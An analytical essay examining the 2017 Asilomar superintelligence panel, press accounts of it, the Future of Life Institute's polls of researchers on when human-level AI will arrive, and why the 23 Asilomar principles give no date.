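The panelists needed a claim about what people will do to conclude that superintelligence will happen, not just that it is possible. They could rely on Sutton's argument from San Juan that progress will continue unless something stops it, because each step brings enough benefit to justify the work and many groups are working on it. If progress continues for long enough and no physical limit prevents it, machines will pass the human level and keep improving. Harris made that condition explicit when he said that only a catastrophe or a similarly world-changing event could prevent superintelligence.

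Chalmers had included the same condition in his own version of the argument, in *The Singularity* (2010). He developed I. J. Good's idea that each generation of machines would create a more intelligent one, and concluded that superintelligence would come "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that prevents intelligent systems from using their ability to create better ones. It could be a disaster, or people could lose interest in creating such machines or deliberately prevent their creation.

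Harris discussed disasters but said little about deliberately preventing superintelligence. Musk also left out that possibility when he told the panel, in Metz's account, "We are headed toward either superintelligence or civilization ending." By 2025 there was an organised campaign for a deliberate halt. Nobel laureates and others signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until experts agree that people can develop it safely. Tegmark, who had moderated the panel in 2017, explained the case for a ban to The World. Such a ban would delay superintelligence without ruling it out, but it could become permanent if the experts never agreed.

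How much the condition matters depends on how long the work takes. Suppose superintelligence has a fixed chance of arriving each year, and there is a separate 0.25% chance each year that a catastrophe or a ban permanently ends the work. No panelist gave figures for these chances, so the 0.25% is only illustrative.

| Chance of arrival each year | Time until arrival is 50% likely, if nothing can stop the work | Chance that it ever arrives, with the 0.25% risk of a permanent stop |
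|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 years | 95% |
| 1% | 69 years | 80% |
| 0.1% | 693 years | 29% |

Someone who ignores the risk of a permanent stop should answer "yes, it will happen" in all three cases, even though the dates are centuries apart, so the answer doesn't indicate when they expect superintelligence. Someone who accounts for the risk and expects slow progress should be much less confident that superintelligence will ever arrive, because there is more time for a permanent stop to occur. A firm "yes" makes sense for someone who either expects superintelligence fairly soon or thinks a permanent stop is very unlikely.

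Bostrom's "probably" was the most careful answer on the panel. Sutton had expressed similar uncertainty about human-level AI, giving it a 10% chance of never happening. He might have answered Tegmark's question with either "yes" or "probably" while holding the same beliefs, so Bostrom and the other panelists may have differed mostly in wording.

### How long after human-level AI

Tegmark told the panel that the timescale made a huge difference. A takeoff of days or less is usually called "hard" and one of years or decades "soft". In a hard takeoff, people would have no time to notice and correct a problem. Nature World News (2017) reported that Hassabis agreed that the timescale mattered, saying that if things moved faster than society could respond, it would be very hard to predict whether the result would be good for humanity.

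Musk's answer started from a more capable AI than the question did. Marketing AI Institute quoted him as saying that if AI became as smart as "the smartest most inventive human", it might surpass all of humanity combined within days. The question started from human-level AI, which only has to match an ordinary person. Suppose a machine matches an ordinary person in January 2040 and the most inventive person in January 2043, then surpasses all of humanity combined five days later. The takeoff lasts about three years if measured from 2040, but only five days if measured from Musk's starting point. This difference could explain some of the apparent disagreement on stage, though not all of it if Musk also expected AI to progress quickly from the ordinary person's level to the most inventive person's.

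Hassabis said that the speed would depend on the architecture that first delivered human-level AI. One reason could be the amount of computing the first system needs. Suppose superintelligence takes a thousand times as much computing as human-level AI. If the first human-level program uses all of its owner's computers, the owner has to wait for hardware to improve. A thousandfold increase is ten doublings, which would take 15 years at the pace on Sutton's graph and a little over eight at the pace Kurzweil had claimed. If the program uses only a thousandth of the owner's computers, the owner can supply the rest the same day. Nobody knows whether more computing would be enough, and better software could shorten the wait, but the example shows why someone could reasonably decline to give a figure before seeing the design.

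A takeoff of days, as in Musk's answer, would have to rely on better software or on computers that already exist, because new chips take months to manufacture and new factories take years to build. Experiments in the physical world would be too slow to contribute much. Ten rounds of redesign in five days would leave half a day for each, including testing the new version, compared with six months each over five years.

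Selman questioned the idea of a single starting point. He told the panel that machines would pass people in a number of areas, "but not in all at the same time". Suppose there are ten areas, machines reach the human level in a new one every three years, and they need six more years in each to become far better than anyone. They would reach the human level in the last area 27 years after the first, and become far better than anyone in it after 33. The takeoff is usually defined as starting with human-level AI, which requires all ten areas, so it would last only the final six years. But machines would already be far better than people in eight areas when it began. People could see most of the change before then, so a six-year takeoff would be less sudden than it sounds.

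In a passage that Big Think quoted from the recording, Kurzweil said that people dismiss each advance, such as chess, Go or self-driving cars, as "not really AI". He expected them to do the same with human-level AI, which would have existed for a few years by the time the controversy died down. If he was right, and superintelligence followed human-level AI within a few years, as some others expected, superintelligence could exist before everyone accepted that human-level AI had arrived. A sufficiently capable system might end the controversy sooner by doing things that nobody could dismiss.

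The title of the workshop panel on self-improving AI, held earlier that week, included "no takeoff" as an option. Conn lists Selman, Katja Grace of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales among the panelists. Tegmark, by contrast, assumed in his question to the main panel that superintelligence would follow, and asked only how long it would take.

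### Whether a slower arrival would be better

Several panelists wanted more time for the transition but had different ideas about how to get it. Guerreschi's *AI leaders agree on urgent need for global governance and oversight* is the best source for this part of the discussion, with passages he transcribed from the video. His transcriptions are rough (he calls one questioner "Eric Rinolson of MIT", almost certainly the economist Erik Brynjolfsson), so their general meaning is more reliable than their exact wording.

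Bostrom thought that a slow transition would be great, but that the speed of AI progress was hard to change because such large forces were driving it. He also expected that the first group to reach superintelligence would gain a huge advantage, which gives every group a reason to hurry. He thought the most practical option was to ensure that the leading group was far enough ahead to slow down for a few months at the critical point. He could see a slow transition only if there were a single project that could stop and think, and he wondered whether that was an argument for a society in which AI was "restricted and unified".

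Hassabis hoped the leading developers would reach an agreement. They might adopt common safety procedures, or jointly decide to verify their systems before going further, even if that took three years. He named coordination as a main problem to work on, because developers in a race would cut corners on safety measures, which add nothing to a system's abilities and may limit them. He expected coordination between national governments to be especially hard.

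Bostrom's plan provides only months for safety work, while Hassabis's could provide years. A project that is six months ahead and stops for six months of testing restarts level with its rival. Three years of testing would require either a three-year lead, which would be extraordinary among well-funded competitors, or a promise from the rivals to stop as well. Hassabis's plan therefore requires more trust, and it depends on competitors being able to check that everyone has kept to the agreement.

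Musk was more concerned about who would control AI, and Bostrom about the race to build it. Musk wanted power over AI to be spread widely, which is difficult to combine with a single project. He told the panel that a good future required a fast connection between people's brains and computers, since typing and speech send information so slowly, and access to AI for anyone who wanted it. Otherwise, he warned, a small group could become dictators. Brynjolfsson then asked whether AI tended towards winner-take-all outcomes, in which whoever is ahead pulls further ahead. If so, wide access is hard to maintain, but if not, there will be more competitors to persuade before anyone can slow down.

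According to 33rd Square, Kurzweil thought that a slow takeoff might be better, but that more time and better engineering would not be enough, because even perfectly safe AI would give a bad result if the political system became totalitarian. One attendee later told the Future of Life Institute that this point had stood out because it made AI safety a social and political problem as well as a technical one. Kurzweil also argued that human-level AI would in effect be human, so making it ethical was the same problem as making people ethical. That doesn't follow, because human-level AI is defined by what a system can do, and a program could match a person at every task but have quite different goals.

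These proposals are different from wanting superintelligence to arrive later. Harris thought that people took too much comfort from distant dates. Anyone reassured to hear that superintelligence is 50 or 100 years away, he said, is assuming that they know how long it will take to build it safely. Whether a date is too soon depends on how long the safety work takes, and 50 years would not be enough if the work took 60. Delay could also prolong suffering, since, as Harris pointed out, more intelligence might cure diseases such as cancer. The panel had no estimate of how long the safety work would take, so it could not say how much delay would be justified.

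### Press accounts of the panel

The Next Web's *Stephen Hawking thinks AI will cure disease if it doesn’t kill us* (2017) cited the panel's answers as evidence that people now disagreed only about when computers would surpass human intelligence. It reported that every member had said yes when Tegmark asked whether superintelligence was likely, omitting Bostrom's "probably" and Harris's exception for a catastrophe. It also generalised from nine people on a stage to everyone. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the conference, did not consider the matter settled. Its *Superintelligence survey*, a public questionnaire connected with Tegmark's book on AI, described the question of when, "if ever", AI would outperform people at all intellectual tasks as a controversy that divided even leading researchers.

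Guerreschi claimed that all the panelists agreed superintelligence "may be just years or a decade away", but the quotations he gives do not support this. They concern how to slow the transition down, who should control AI and what safety procedures developers should adopt, and none gives a date. "Years" was the common answer to a different question, how long superintelligence would take after human-level AI. Even if human-level AI came in 2029, as Kurzweil forecast unusually early, and superintelligence followed three years later, it would arrive in 2032, fifteen years after the panel. Hassabis told Metz in 2018 that people should use the calm period to prepare for when things became serious "in the decades to come".

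The same confusion appears in other reports. Big Think wrote that the panelists agreed superintelligence would come, that it was "just a matter of when", and that the predictions "ranged from days to years". Read literally, this means that somebody on stage expected superintelligence within the week. The article's evidence was Musk's remark, but it turned his "if" into a statement that AI "will" one day reach the threshold, and his "could be only a matter of days" into something that would definitely happen. (The article also called Hassabis's company "MIT's DeepMind", though Google owned it.)

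Nature World News reported that Bostrom expected superintelligence "in the next few decades" and that no panelist thought it would take more than 100 years. Both statements could refer to the time from 2017 or to the time from human-level AI, and the article switches between the two without distinguishing them. If Bostrom meant the time from 2017, his arrival date was well beyond Guerreschi's "years or a decade". If he meant the time from human-level AI, he expected a much slower takeoff than the "years" that 33rd Square described as the consensus. His cell in the table has a dash because the article doesn't make clear which he meant.

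Marketing AI Institute reported that the panel was asked how long superintelligence would take to arrive after human-level AI. 33rd Square wrote only that Tegmark had asked "when this may happen", although his comment about hard and soft takeoff shows that he meant the same question. An answer of "years" therefore counts from the arrival of human-level AI.

### What nine invited speakers can show

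The nine were not a random sample. At least seven had also been in San Juan: the four speakers from the 2015 session, plus Russell, Hassabis and Harris. Tallinn and Musk had helped pay for the Asilomar meeting. Bostrom had written the best-known book on superintelligence, Chalmers had published a long paper on the intelligence explosion, and Kurzweil had predicted for decades that machines would overtake people. The organisers chose a panel that could discuss the consequences of superintelligence, which is hard to do with someone who dismisses the subject.

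Nine people would be a small sample even if they had been picked at random. If only 72% of AI researchers thought superintelligence possible, nine picked at random would still all say yes about one time in twenty. The format also made disagreement awkward, because the panelists answered in turn, in front of their colleagues and a camera, and each heard the previous answers. The laughter at Musk's "No" suggests that the audience already knew what everyone would say.

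Oren Etzioni, who had sat on a panel that morning, is the best-documented critic among those who attended. In March 2018, at a conference in Palm Springs, Harris debated the dangers of AI with the roboticist Rodney Brooks. Harris said that an arms race might leave researchers too little time to make superintelligence safe, and Brooks replied, "This is something you have made up." Etzioni spoke next and argued that existing systems were so limited that worrying about superintelligence made no sense. By Metz's account, he said that the people who sided with Musk were philosophers, social scientists and writers, and that among AI scientists the case for worrying now was "very much a fringe argument". The Asilomar panel only partly fits this description, since Bostrom, Chalmers and Harris were philosophers or writers and Musk and Tallinn were entrepreneurs, but Russell, Selman, Hassabis and Kurzweil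 had all worked on AI.

Yann LeCun also attended. At a dinner in November 2014, he and others from Facebook had tried to persuade Musk that his fears were mistaken. Khatchadourian quoted another leading researcher, unnamed, who was no more worried about superintelligence than about "overpopulation on Mars". Andrew Ng of Baidu, who was on one of the economics panels at Asilomar, had made the same comparison in public.

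Etzioni, LeCun and Ng might all have answered "yes" to Tegmark's first question, whether superintelligence was possible, and perhaps "yes" or "it's complicated" to whether it would happen. Etzioni had already granted that it might exist in a million years. The comparison to overpopulation on Mars also treats the problem as remote but possible, since people could settle there and have enough children. The three would have disagreed with Musk about how soon superintelligence would arrive and how dangerous it would be.

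Some people would have rejected the question. Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist at Microsoft, told Khatchadourian that the argument was really about religion and that even calling it a debate was a mistake. Conn's photograph caption does not list Lanier among the attendees, and a panel that included him would probably not have been unanimous.

The agreement at Asilomar is better evidence of what AI researchers were willing to say in public. Before these conferences most researchers avoided or dismissed the subject, but by 2017 Selman, Russell and Hassabis could say "yes" in front of many of their colleagues without embarrassment. Saying "yes" did not require sharing Musk's expectations. Hassabis seriously gave the answer that Musk joked about, and a year later he still considered Musk's views extreme.

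## The polls of attendees

AI researchers at both conferences answered a poll about when human-level AI would arrive. The results appear in a few sentences on the Future of Life Institute's website and in a book by its president, Max Tegmark. These sentences give the Puerto Rico median as either 2045 or 2055, and their only figure for Asilomar is 2047. They include almost nothing about how the polls were conducted.

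### The published figures

The year 2045 comes from *The Top Myths About Advanced AI*, a Future of Life Institute web page for general readers. The page describes surveys that ask AI researchers when human-level AI will have at least a 50% chance of existing. It reports that the "average (median)" answer at the Puerto Rico conference was 2045, but that some researchers guessed hundreds of years or more.

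The passage also appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Benefits & Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, an introduction to the subject. Earlier on the page, the institute wrote that most AI researchers at the 2015 Puerto Rico conference guessed that human-level AI would arrive before 2060.

In *Life 3.0*, Tegmark (2017) used almost the same sentence as the myths page but put the San Juan median at 2055. Later in the book he wrote that about half of the AI experts there had guessed 2055 or earlier, and that at a follow-up conference two years later "this had dropped to 2047". He did not name the follow-up, but the date fits Asilomar.

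| Meeting | Source | Whose answers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Juan 2015 | Future of Life Institute, page on myths | AI researchers | Median 2045, with some at hundreds of years or more |
| San Juan 2015 | Future of Life Institute, page on benefits and risks | AI researchers | Most before 2060 |
| San Juan 2015 | Tegmark, chapter 1 | AI researchers | Median 2055, with some at hundreds of years or more |
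| San Juan 2015 | Tegmark, chapter 4 | AI experts | About half by 2055 |
| Asilomar 2017 | Tegmark, chapter 4 | Not stated | About half by 2047 |

It is unclear when the institute first published the 2045 sentence, or whether it ever gave a different year. The reading list on the myths page includes *Life 3.0* and the Asilomar talks, so the institute was still editing that page in 2017 or later, but it did not change its own figure to match the book's. The 2060 sentence had its present wording by February 2018, when a blogger reposted the opening of *Benefits & Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, including the misprint "AI researches", which is still on the institute's page. The blogger's copy stops before the passage about 2045.

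The Future of Life Institute held a third meeting, Beneficial AGI 2019, in Puerto Rico in January 2019. The short notice of it beside the institute's *AI conference* (2015) mentions no poll, but a notice that short would probably not mention one even if there had been one.

### Nine invented answers

A small example makes it easier to see what these figures can and can't mean. Suppose nine researchers in San Juan name these 50% years:

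2030, 2035, 2040, 2045, 2045, 2055, 2075, 2215, 2515

The median is the fifth answer, 2045. The mean is 2117, which is nowhere near anyone's answer. Nearly all of the difference comes from the two most sceptical people, without whom the mean is 2046. If the person who answered 2515 had said 3015, the mean would have risen to 2173 and the median would have stayed at 2045. This is a good reason to report a median, but a reader who sees only "2045" can't tell whether the sceptics expected to wait 60 years or 1,000.

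Now suppose the fifth researcher says 2055 instead of 2045, and everyone else gives the same answer as before.

| | Fifth researcher says 2045 | Fifth researcher says 2055 |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mean | 2117 | 2118 |
| Answers before 2060 | 6 of 9 | 6 of 9 |

If one person changes their answer by ten years, the median moves by ten years. The two medians conflict, but "most before 2060" is true in both cases, so the institute's two web pages don't contradict each other, and the 2060 sentence doesn't contradict the book.

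A median 50% year can also come from a group that disagrees about the date. Of the original nine answers, two were 2045, three were earlier and four were later. Even the two people who named 2045 meant only that human-level AI had an even chance of existing by then. Averaging the researchers' probabilities gives a later date than the median. If each researcher thinks that human-level AI has a constant chance of arriving each year, their average probability that it exists by 2045 is 42%. The average does not reach 50% until about 2055, because the sceptics give such low probabilities for the next few decades.

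A median of 2045 means that half of the respondents thought human-level AI would be at least as likely as not to exist by then, so "the experts predicted 2045" is a poor summary.

### Why San Juan has two medians

Tegmark did not explain in the book why his figure differs from the institute's, so every explanation is conjecture.

The simplest explanation is that somebody changed or mistyped a number. The sentences in the book and on the myths page match almost word for word, so one was probably copied from the other. If Tegmark adapted the web page for the book, he may have corrected 2045 to 2055 after checking the results, and the institute may have left the old figure online. The 2055 figure could also be a slip, although he used it again three chapters later and compared it with the Asilomar figure.

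Both medians could also be right if people calculated them differently from the same answers. In the second version of the example, where the median is 2055, suppose the two most sceptical researchers answer "never". If the organisers count "never" as later than any year, the median stays at 2055. If they exclude those two because they named no year, the median of the remaining seven answers is 2045. An even number of answers could also produce different medians. If there are ten answers, and the fifth is 2045 and the sixth is 2055, the usual method gives 2050, but a person counting quickly might report either of the middle answers.

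The two figures could describe different groups. One may include only researchers who built AI systems, while the other may also include people who studied AI's risks or economics. The texts use the term "AI researchers" for both figures, which counts against this explanation, but the term is loose enough to cover several ways of counting.

If the question asked "how many years from now", as the institute's description of such surveys suggests, people probably answered in round numbers. Thirty years from San Juan is 2045 and forty is 2055, while thirty years from Asilomar is 2047. Someone who remembered "thirty years" from Asilomar and mistakenly added it to 2015 would get 2045 for San Juan. This mistake was possible only if the institute wrote its sentence after January 2017.

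The year 2055 seems slightly more likely to be right. It appears twice in a book whose author helped to organise the meeting, and it fits better with the use of 2060 in the other sentence. 2060 is the next round number after 2055, but a writer who knew that the median was 2045 could have made a stronger claim by writing "before 2050". This evidence is weak, and the book's two mentions are not independent, so anyone who cites the San Juan poll should give both years.

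### The change between the two meetings

Tegmark's word "dropped" suggests that experts came to expect human-level AI sooner, but whether they did depends on which San Juan figure is right. On his figures, the median moved eight years earlier in two years, and the expected wait fell from forty years to thirty. With the institute's figure for San Juan, the median moved two years later, from 2045 to 2047, and the wait stayed at thirty years.

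If the drop was real, AlphaGo's surprisingly early win over Lee Sedol between the meetings would be an obvious explanation. But the group had also changed. Asilomar was nearly twice as large, and a bigger share of its attendees came from DeepMind and OpenAI. People who join companies that are trying to build human-level AI probably expect it sooner than other researchers do.

New people can lower the median even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose the nine researchers whose median was 2055 all return and repeat their answers, and two newcomers say 2035 and 2047. The median of the eleven answers is 2047. To separate a change of opinion from a change in who attended, the organisers would need to compare the answers of people who attended both meetings, but they have not published individual answers in any of these texts.

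### What the polls leave out

The institute promised the San Juan attendees that it would not share anyone's statements without permission. That could explain why it did not attach names to the answers, but an anonymous table would have kept the promise. The missing details would help a reader interpret the results:

- The exact question. A 50% year differs from a best guess. Someone may think that 2040 is the most likely single year but that human-level AI has only a 35% chance of existing by then, because the remaining chance is spread over centuries. The institute described a 50% question on one page and wrote that people "guessed" a date on the other.
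- The definition of human-level AI. In his book, Tegmark defined it as the ability to do any cognitive task at least as well as humans. On its introductory page, the institute described AGI as outperforming people at nearly every cognitive task. A machine that beat people at everything except, say, writing novels would meet the institute's standard but not Tegmark's. There is no sign of which definition, if any, the respondents had in front of them.
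- The number of respondents. The 2015 biographies include 20 university researchers in AI and computer science. Adding everyone from DeepMind and Google makes 31, although some of Google's people were not researchers, and adding the staff of the Future of Humanity Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute makes 41. The poll could have covered any of these groups, or only some of the people in them.
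- The response rate. Researchers who think the question is silly are probably more likely to skip it and also more likely to expect a long wait. If three people who would have said "centuries" had refused to join the original nine, their silence would have kept the median at 2045 instead of 2065.
- The spread. "Hundreds of years or more" shows that some answers were very late, but it does not show how many, or how early the earliest were. A median of 2045 would mean something different if a quarter of the group expected human-level AI by 2025.
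- Whether people could answer "never". Tegmark wrote elsewhere in the book that some leading experts guessed "never", without linking this to either conference. If the San Juan poll required a year, "hundreds of years or more" may include people who meant "never".
- The method and the timing. A show of hands lets people see how their colleagues vote, while a written ballot does not. In San Juan, Sutton told the audience on the Saturday that he gave human-level AI a 50% chance by 2040. People who answered after hearing him may have started from his date and adjusted it.

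A small conference poll can define its milestone and ask for probabilities. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* (2014) describes how Seth Baum and colleagues asked 21 people at a 2009 conference on artificial general intelligence when a machine would pass a Turing test by convincing people in conversation that it is human. Respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of this. AI Impacts, a group that collects forecasts about AI, listed the respondents' backgrounds and warned that people who attend such a conference are probably unusually optimistic about dates. It published this summary four days before the San Juan meeting opened.

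The treatment of "never" can be just as clear. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* separates its 2026 expert panel's estimates of the chance that AGI will exist before 2100 from their estimates of the year it will arrive if it does. This can reveal that two groups with the same median year disagree about whether AGI will arrive at all.

### From disagreement to early research

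The institute did not present the San Juan result as a forecast. It used the poll to argue that people should start work on AI safety soon. Written out in steps, its argument is:

1. Leading AI researchers disagree about when human-level AI will arrive, with estimates from decades to centuries.
2. So nobody knows when it will arrive, and nobody can rule out this century.
3. The research needed to make it safe may take decades.
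4. So that research should start now.

The researchers' disagreement doesn't prove that nobody knows the answer, because one of them might. If one says 2035 and another says 2215, an outsider also needs a reason to think that neither is more reliable. The institute offered some historical examples. In a proposal for the summer of 1956, John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky and two colleagues wrote that they thought ten people could make a significant advance in two months towards machines that use language and improve themselves. In 1933, the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. These examples show that eminent scientists have been both too optimistic and too pessimistic, but not how often, because the institute chose striking cases.

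The second step does not require disagreement either. If all nine researchers in the example had said 2045, each would still have seen a 50% chance that human-level AI would not exist by then. Most of the uncertainty would remain, but a poll that asked only for a 50% year would not have measured it.

The institute also used a poll about when machines would match human intelligence to answer the question of how long they would take to greatly surpass it. A researcher who expects human-level AI in 2045 and a sixty-year takeoff does not expect superintelligence this century. The difference matters less for safety research than for predicting when superintelligence will arrive, because human-level systems could already be dangerous.

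On its two pages, the institute drew different lessons from the same poll. On the myths page, it concluded from the spread of answers that "we simply don't know". On the introductory page, it used the majority's guess of a date before 2060 as a reason to begin safety research. That guess is not much of a reason if the answers contain no information about the date, so the two uses are compatible only if the poll is weak evidence, enough to make human-level AI by 2060 a serious possibility but not enough to predict it.

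The roboticist Rodney Brooks told Tegmark in December 2014 that he was certain human-level AI would not arrive in Tegmark's lifetime. When Tegmark asked whether he meant 99%, Brooks replied, "No wimpy 99%. 100%." A poll should lower Brooks's confidence only if he thinks the respondents are about as good at judging the question as he is.

The last step depends on how long the research takes. Suppose it takes thirty years and human-level AI has the same chance of arriving each year. The table shows the chance that human-level AI arrives before the research is finished, for three different estimates of the year by which it is 50% likely to have arrived.

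| 50% year | Research starts in 2015 | Research starts in 2025 | Extra risk from waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2045 | 50% | 60% | 10 points |
| 2055 | 41% | 50% | 9 points |
| 2215 | 10% | 13% | 3 points |

The conflict between 2045 and 2055 barely matters here, since waiting ten years adds about the same risk in both cases. Even a sceptic who expects human-level AI to take two centuries has some reason to start early. Asking researchers for the year by which they saw a 10% chance of human-level AI would have been more useful than asking about a 50% chance, because the danger comes from an early arrival. The answers would also have shown whether the sceptics were confident in their distant dates or had only given the middle of a very wide range.

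The institute compared safety research to home insurance, which people buy because a fire is possible, even if they don't expect one. By the same reasoning, a non-negligible risk is enough to justify a modest investment. Suppose ten extra years of research cost $100 million, ten times as much as Musk's grant programme, and remove the sceptic's three percentage points of extra risk. The research is worth the money if human-level AI arriving before the safety work is done would cost more than about $3.3 billion on average. Most people who think there is any serious danger would put the cost much higher.

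Insurance companies, however, know roughly how often houses burn down, and a policy pays a fixed sum. Nobody has comparable figures for AI, and early research might turn out to be useless. In 2015 nobody knew how human-level AI would be designed. Suppose researchers who waited until 2025 would learn enough about the design to finish in fifteen years instead of thirty. They would finish in 2040 instead of 2045, and for someone who saw a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2045, the chance of finishing too late would fall from 50% to 44%. Waiting would then be safer. Starting early is better if it speeds up later work, for example by training people or finding problems that apply to many designs. The poll had no question about whether it would, although that matters more to the argument than whether the median was 2045 or 2055.

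People also disagree about the downsides of early safety research. On its myths page, the institute wrote that Andrew Ng cared about AI safety but was uninterested in long-term risks because he had a longer timeline for human-level AI and gave priority to nearer problems. In *Life 3.0*, Tegmark recalled a conversation in which Ng also felt that worrying about AI risk could be a harmful distraction and slow the progress of AI. Someone who holds that view may oppose early safety research even after accepting that nobody knows when human-level AI will arrive.

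## Why the Asilomar principles name no date

The Future of Life Institute polled attendees about dates at both meetings, but neither of the main statements that came out of them, the open letter that followed San Juan and the 23 Asilomar principles, gives a date for human-level AI. The organisers' accounts of the drafting do not explain the omission. Part of the reason is probably that each principle needed the support of at least 90% of attendees at Asilomar.

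### The open letter and the research priorities

Galef (2015) announced the letter in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* on 11 January 2015, six days after the San Juan meeting ended. Three texts share the title *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*. The Future of Life Institute (2015) has the letter on its website, with a misleading date of 28 October. Russell, Dietterich and colleagues (2015) printed the letter in *AI Magazine* under ten names. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) wrote the longer accompanying document, which lists the research in detail.

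The letter contains no forecast because it never mentions human-level AI or superintelligence. Signers agreed that AI research "is progressing steadily", that its impact on society would probably increase, and that work on making AI robust and beneficial was "both important and timely". People could sign whether they expected human-level AI in ten years or three hundred. Yann LeCun, Oren Etzioni and Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, signed alongside Nick Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Elon Musk. Dileep George, one of the ten authors in *AI Magazine*, had told the San Juan audience that researchers would probably solve the fundamental problems within twenty years, so at least one author had a time scale to offer and left it out.

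The longer document does discuss AI that could "surpass human performance in most cognitive tasks", in a separate part on long-term research. Russell and colleagues argued that additional research was justified if there was a "non-negligible probability" of achieving such AI "in the foreseeable future". They acknowledged that researchers' estimates of the probability "vary widely", but thought that few would confidently call it negligible, given the record of such predictions. Besides Rutherford's dismissal of nuclear energy, they cited Richard Woolley, Britain's Astronomer Royal, who called interplanetary travel "utter bilge" in 1956, six years before a spacecraft flew past Venus.

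The document gives no number for either "non-negligible" or "foreseeable". One reader could take them to mean a 20% chance within thirty years and another a 1% chance within a century, and both could accept the argument. The document also accommodates people who doubted an intelligence explosion. It quotes a 2008–09 panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main professional body, which reported "overall skepticism" about the prospect but still recommended research to define it better.

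The Future of Life Institute was more definite in its *AI FAQ* (2015), which answers questions about the letter and which nobody had to sign. The institute wrote that "we don't know when (or even if)" machines will match people at all cognitive tasks. It added that most of the AI researchers in San Juan put the odds above 50% for this century. That is consistent with either of the medians later published for the meeting, 2045 and 2055, but much weaker than either.

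### How the organisers drafted the principles

The purpose of the Asilomar conference, according to the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), was to discern the AI community's shared vision for AI, "should it exist". The organisers worked in five steps:

1. They reviewed existing reports on AI's opportunities and threats, and compiled a long list of opinions on how people should manage the technology.
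2. They condensed the list into principles by looking for overlaps and ways to simplify.
3. Before the conference, they surveyed attendees, who suggested improvements and additional principles. The organisers then revised the list significantly.
4. At Asilomar, small groups discussed the revised list. They wrote several new principles, improved others and, in several cases, produced competing versions of the same one.
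5. The organisers surveyed all the attendees on each version of each principle. The final list has 23 principles, each with the support of at least 90% of participants.

Patrick Lin, a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University who attended, thought the exercise was valuable because it drew on earlier work. In an interview with Conn (2017), *Patrick Lin Interview*, he called the result "something like a meta-analysis" of proposals from groups such as Stanford, the engineering association IEEE and the White House. This method favours opinions that many people already hold. An opinion found in only one report could easily be dropped when the organisers looked for overlaps, and one that divided the attendees would fail the final survey.

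The institute's account includes no rejected drafts, earlier wording or vote counts. Gizmodo Australia reported that discussions were often contentious, but did not say which principles people argued about. In comments the institute collected from signers, Francesca Rossi said that she would have made the principle on aligning AI with human values "even more general", so that it also covered systems that work closely with people. The final version covers only "highly autonomous" systems. It is unclear whether anyone put a broader version to the vote or ever proposed a principle with a date.

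A 90% rule gives a small minority a veto. If the 149 people with published biographies had all voted, 15 opponents could have blocked a principle. (*Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024), a critique of the principles, puts attendance at over 1,000, almost certainly by mistake.) But the rule applied to each principle separately, so it did not require 90% of attendees to support the whole list. Each of the 23 principles could have passed with 14 opponents. That would allow 322 objections in total, more than two per person, so in theory every principle could have passed even if every attendee had disagreed with at least two.

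### Principles 19 to 23

The last five principles in the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) are under the heading "Longer-term Issues", which is the closest the list comes to a forecast. The introduction mentions the "decades and centuries ahead", but only as the period when AI will offer opportunities.

| Principle | What it requires | Wording that avoids a date |
|---|---|---|
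| 19. Capability Caution | Avoiding strong assumptions about "upper limits on future AI capabilities" | "There being no consensus" |
| 20. Importance | Planning for advanced AI with appropriate care and resources | It "could represent a profound change" |
| 21. Risks | Planning for risks and reducing them | Efforts should match the "expected impact" |
| 22. Recursive Self-Improvement | Strict safety and control measures | For systems whose design "could lead to" rapid growth in quality or quantity |
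| 23. Common Good | Serving widely shared ideals and all of humanity | Superintelligence "should only be developed" on these terms |

Principle 19 covers only assumptions about upper limits on AI, so it cautions against being confident that machines will never outperform people, but not against being just as confident that superintelligence will arrive by 2030. A person can follow the principle and still think that superintelligence is unlikely, as long as they don't plan as if it were impossible. Gizmodo Australia went further in its paraphrase, telling readers never to "underestimate the power of artificial superintelligence".

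The superintelligence panel was unanimous, but at least 90% of the attendees accepted principle 19, a text that begins with a statement that there is no consensus about AI's upper limits. The larger group's vote is better evidence of what people at the conference were prepared to endorse. In its 2015 FAQ, the institute had also written that there was "no consensus" about how quickly human-level or superhuman AI would arrive.

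Because principle 20 says "could", someone who sees only a small chance of profound change can accept it. Kay Firth-Butterfield, a law professor who signed the principles, thought they should go further in one respect. She expected AI to bring profound change "even before it is 'advanced'", which would make planning urgent whatever happened with human-level AI.

Principle 21 measures risks by their expected impact, which is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. Suppose two attendees agree about how bad a catastrophe would be, but one gives it a 10% chance and the other a 0.1% chance. Both can vote for the principle, although by their own estimates one should want a hundred times as much effort as the other. The principle also sets no date for the effort to start. Someone who expects the danger in two centuries could support the principle and do nothing for the next hundred years.

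Lin had a different concern about principle 21, which was that multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous harm can give a misleadingly large result. He offered 0.000001% as an example. If that were the probability of everyone alive in 2017 dying, the expected number of deaths among those roughly 7.5 billion people would be 75. Including 10 trillion people who might live in the future raises the figure to about 100,000. "Commensurate" effort therefore depends on both the probability and who is counted, and the principle specifies neither.

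Principle 22 is the only one about takeoff speed. It applies when someone designs a system that could improve or copy itself rapidly, whether that happens in 2020 or 2120. Someone who thinks such a system is impossible can still vote for strict controls on it, because they expect the rule never to apply. Likewise, people who want superintelligence soon and people who would prefer that nobody ever built it can both agree with Principle 23 that it should benefit all of humanity.

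### Why a date would probably have failed

Tegmark reported 2047 as the median year by which Asilomar attendees gave human-level AI a 50% chance of existing. Only about half of them could therefore have honestly supported a principle stating that human-level AI is at least as likely as not to exist by 2047. To win 90% of the votes, the organisers would have had to choose a later year that about nine in ten attendees considered late enough.

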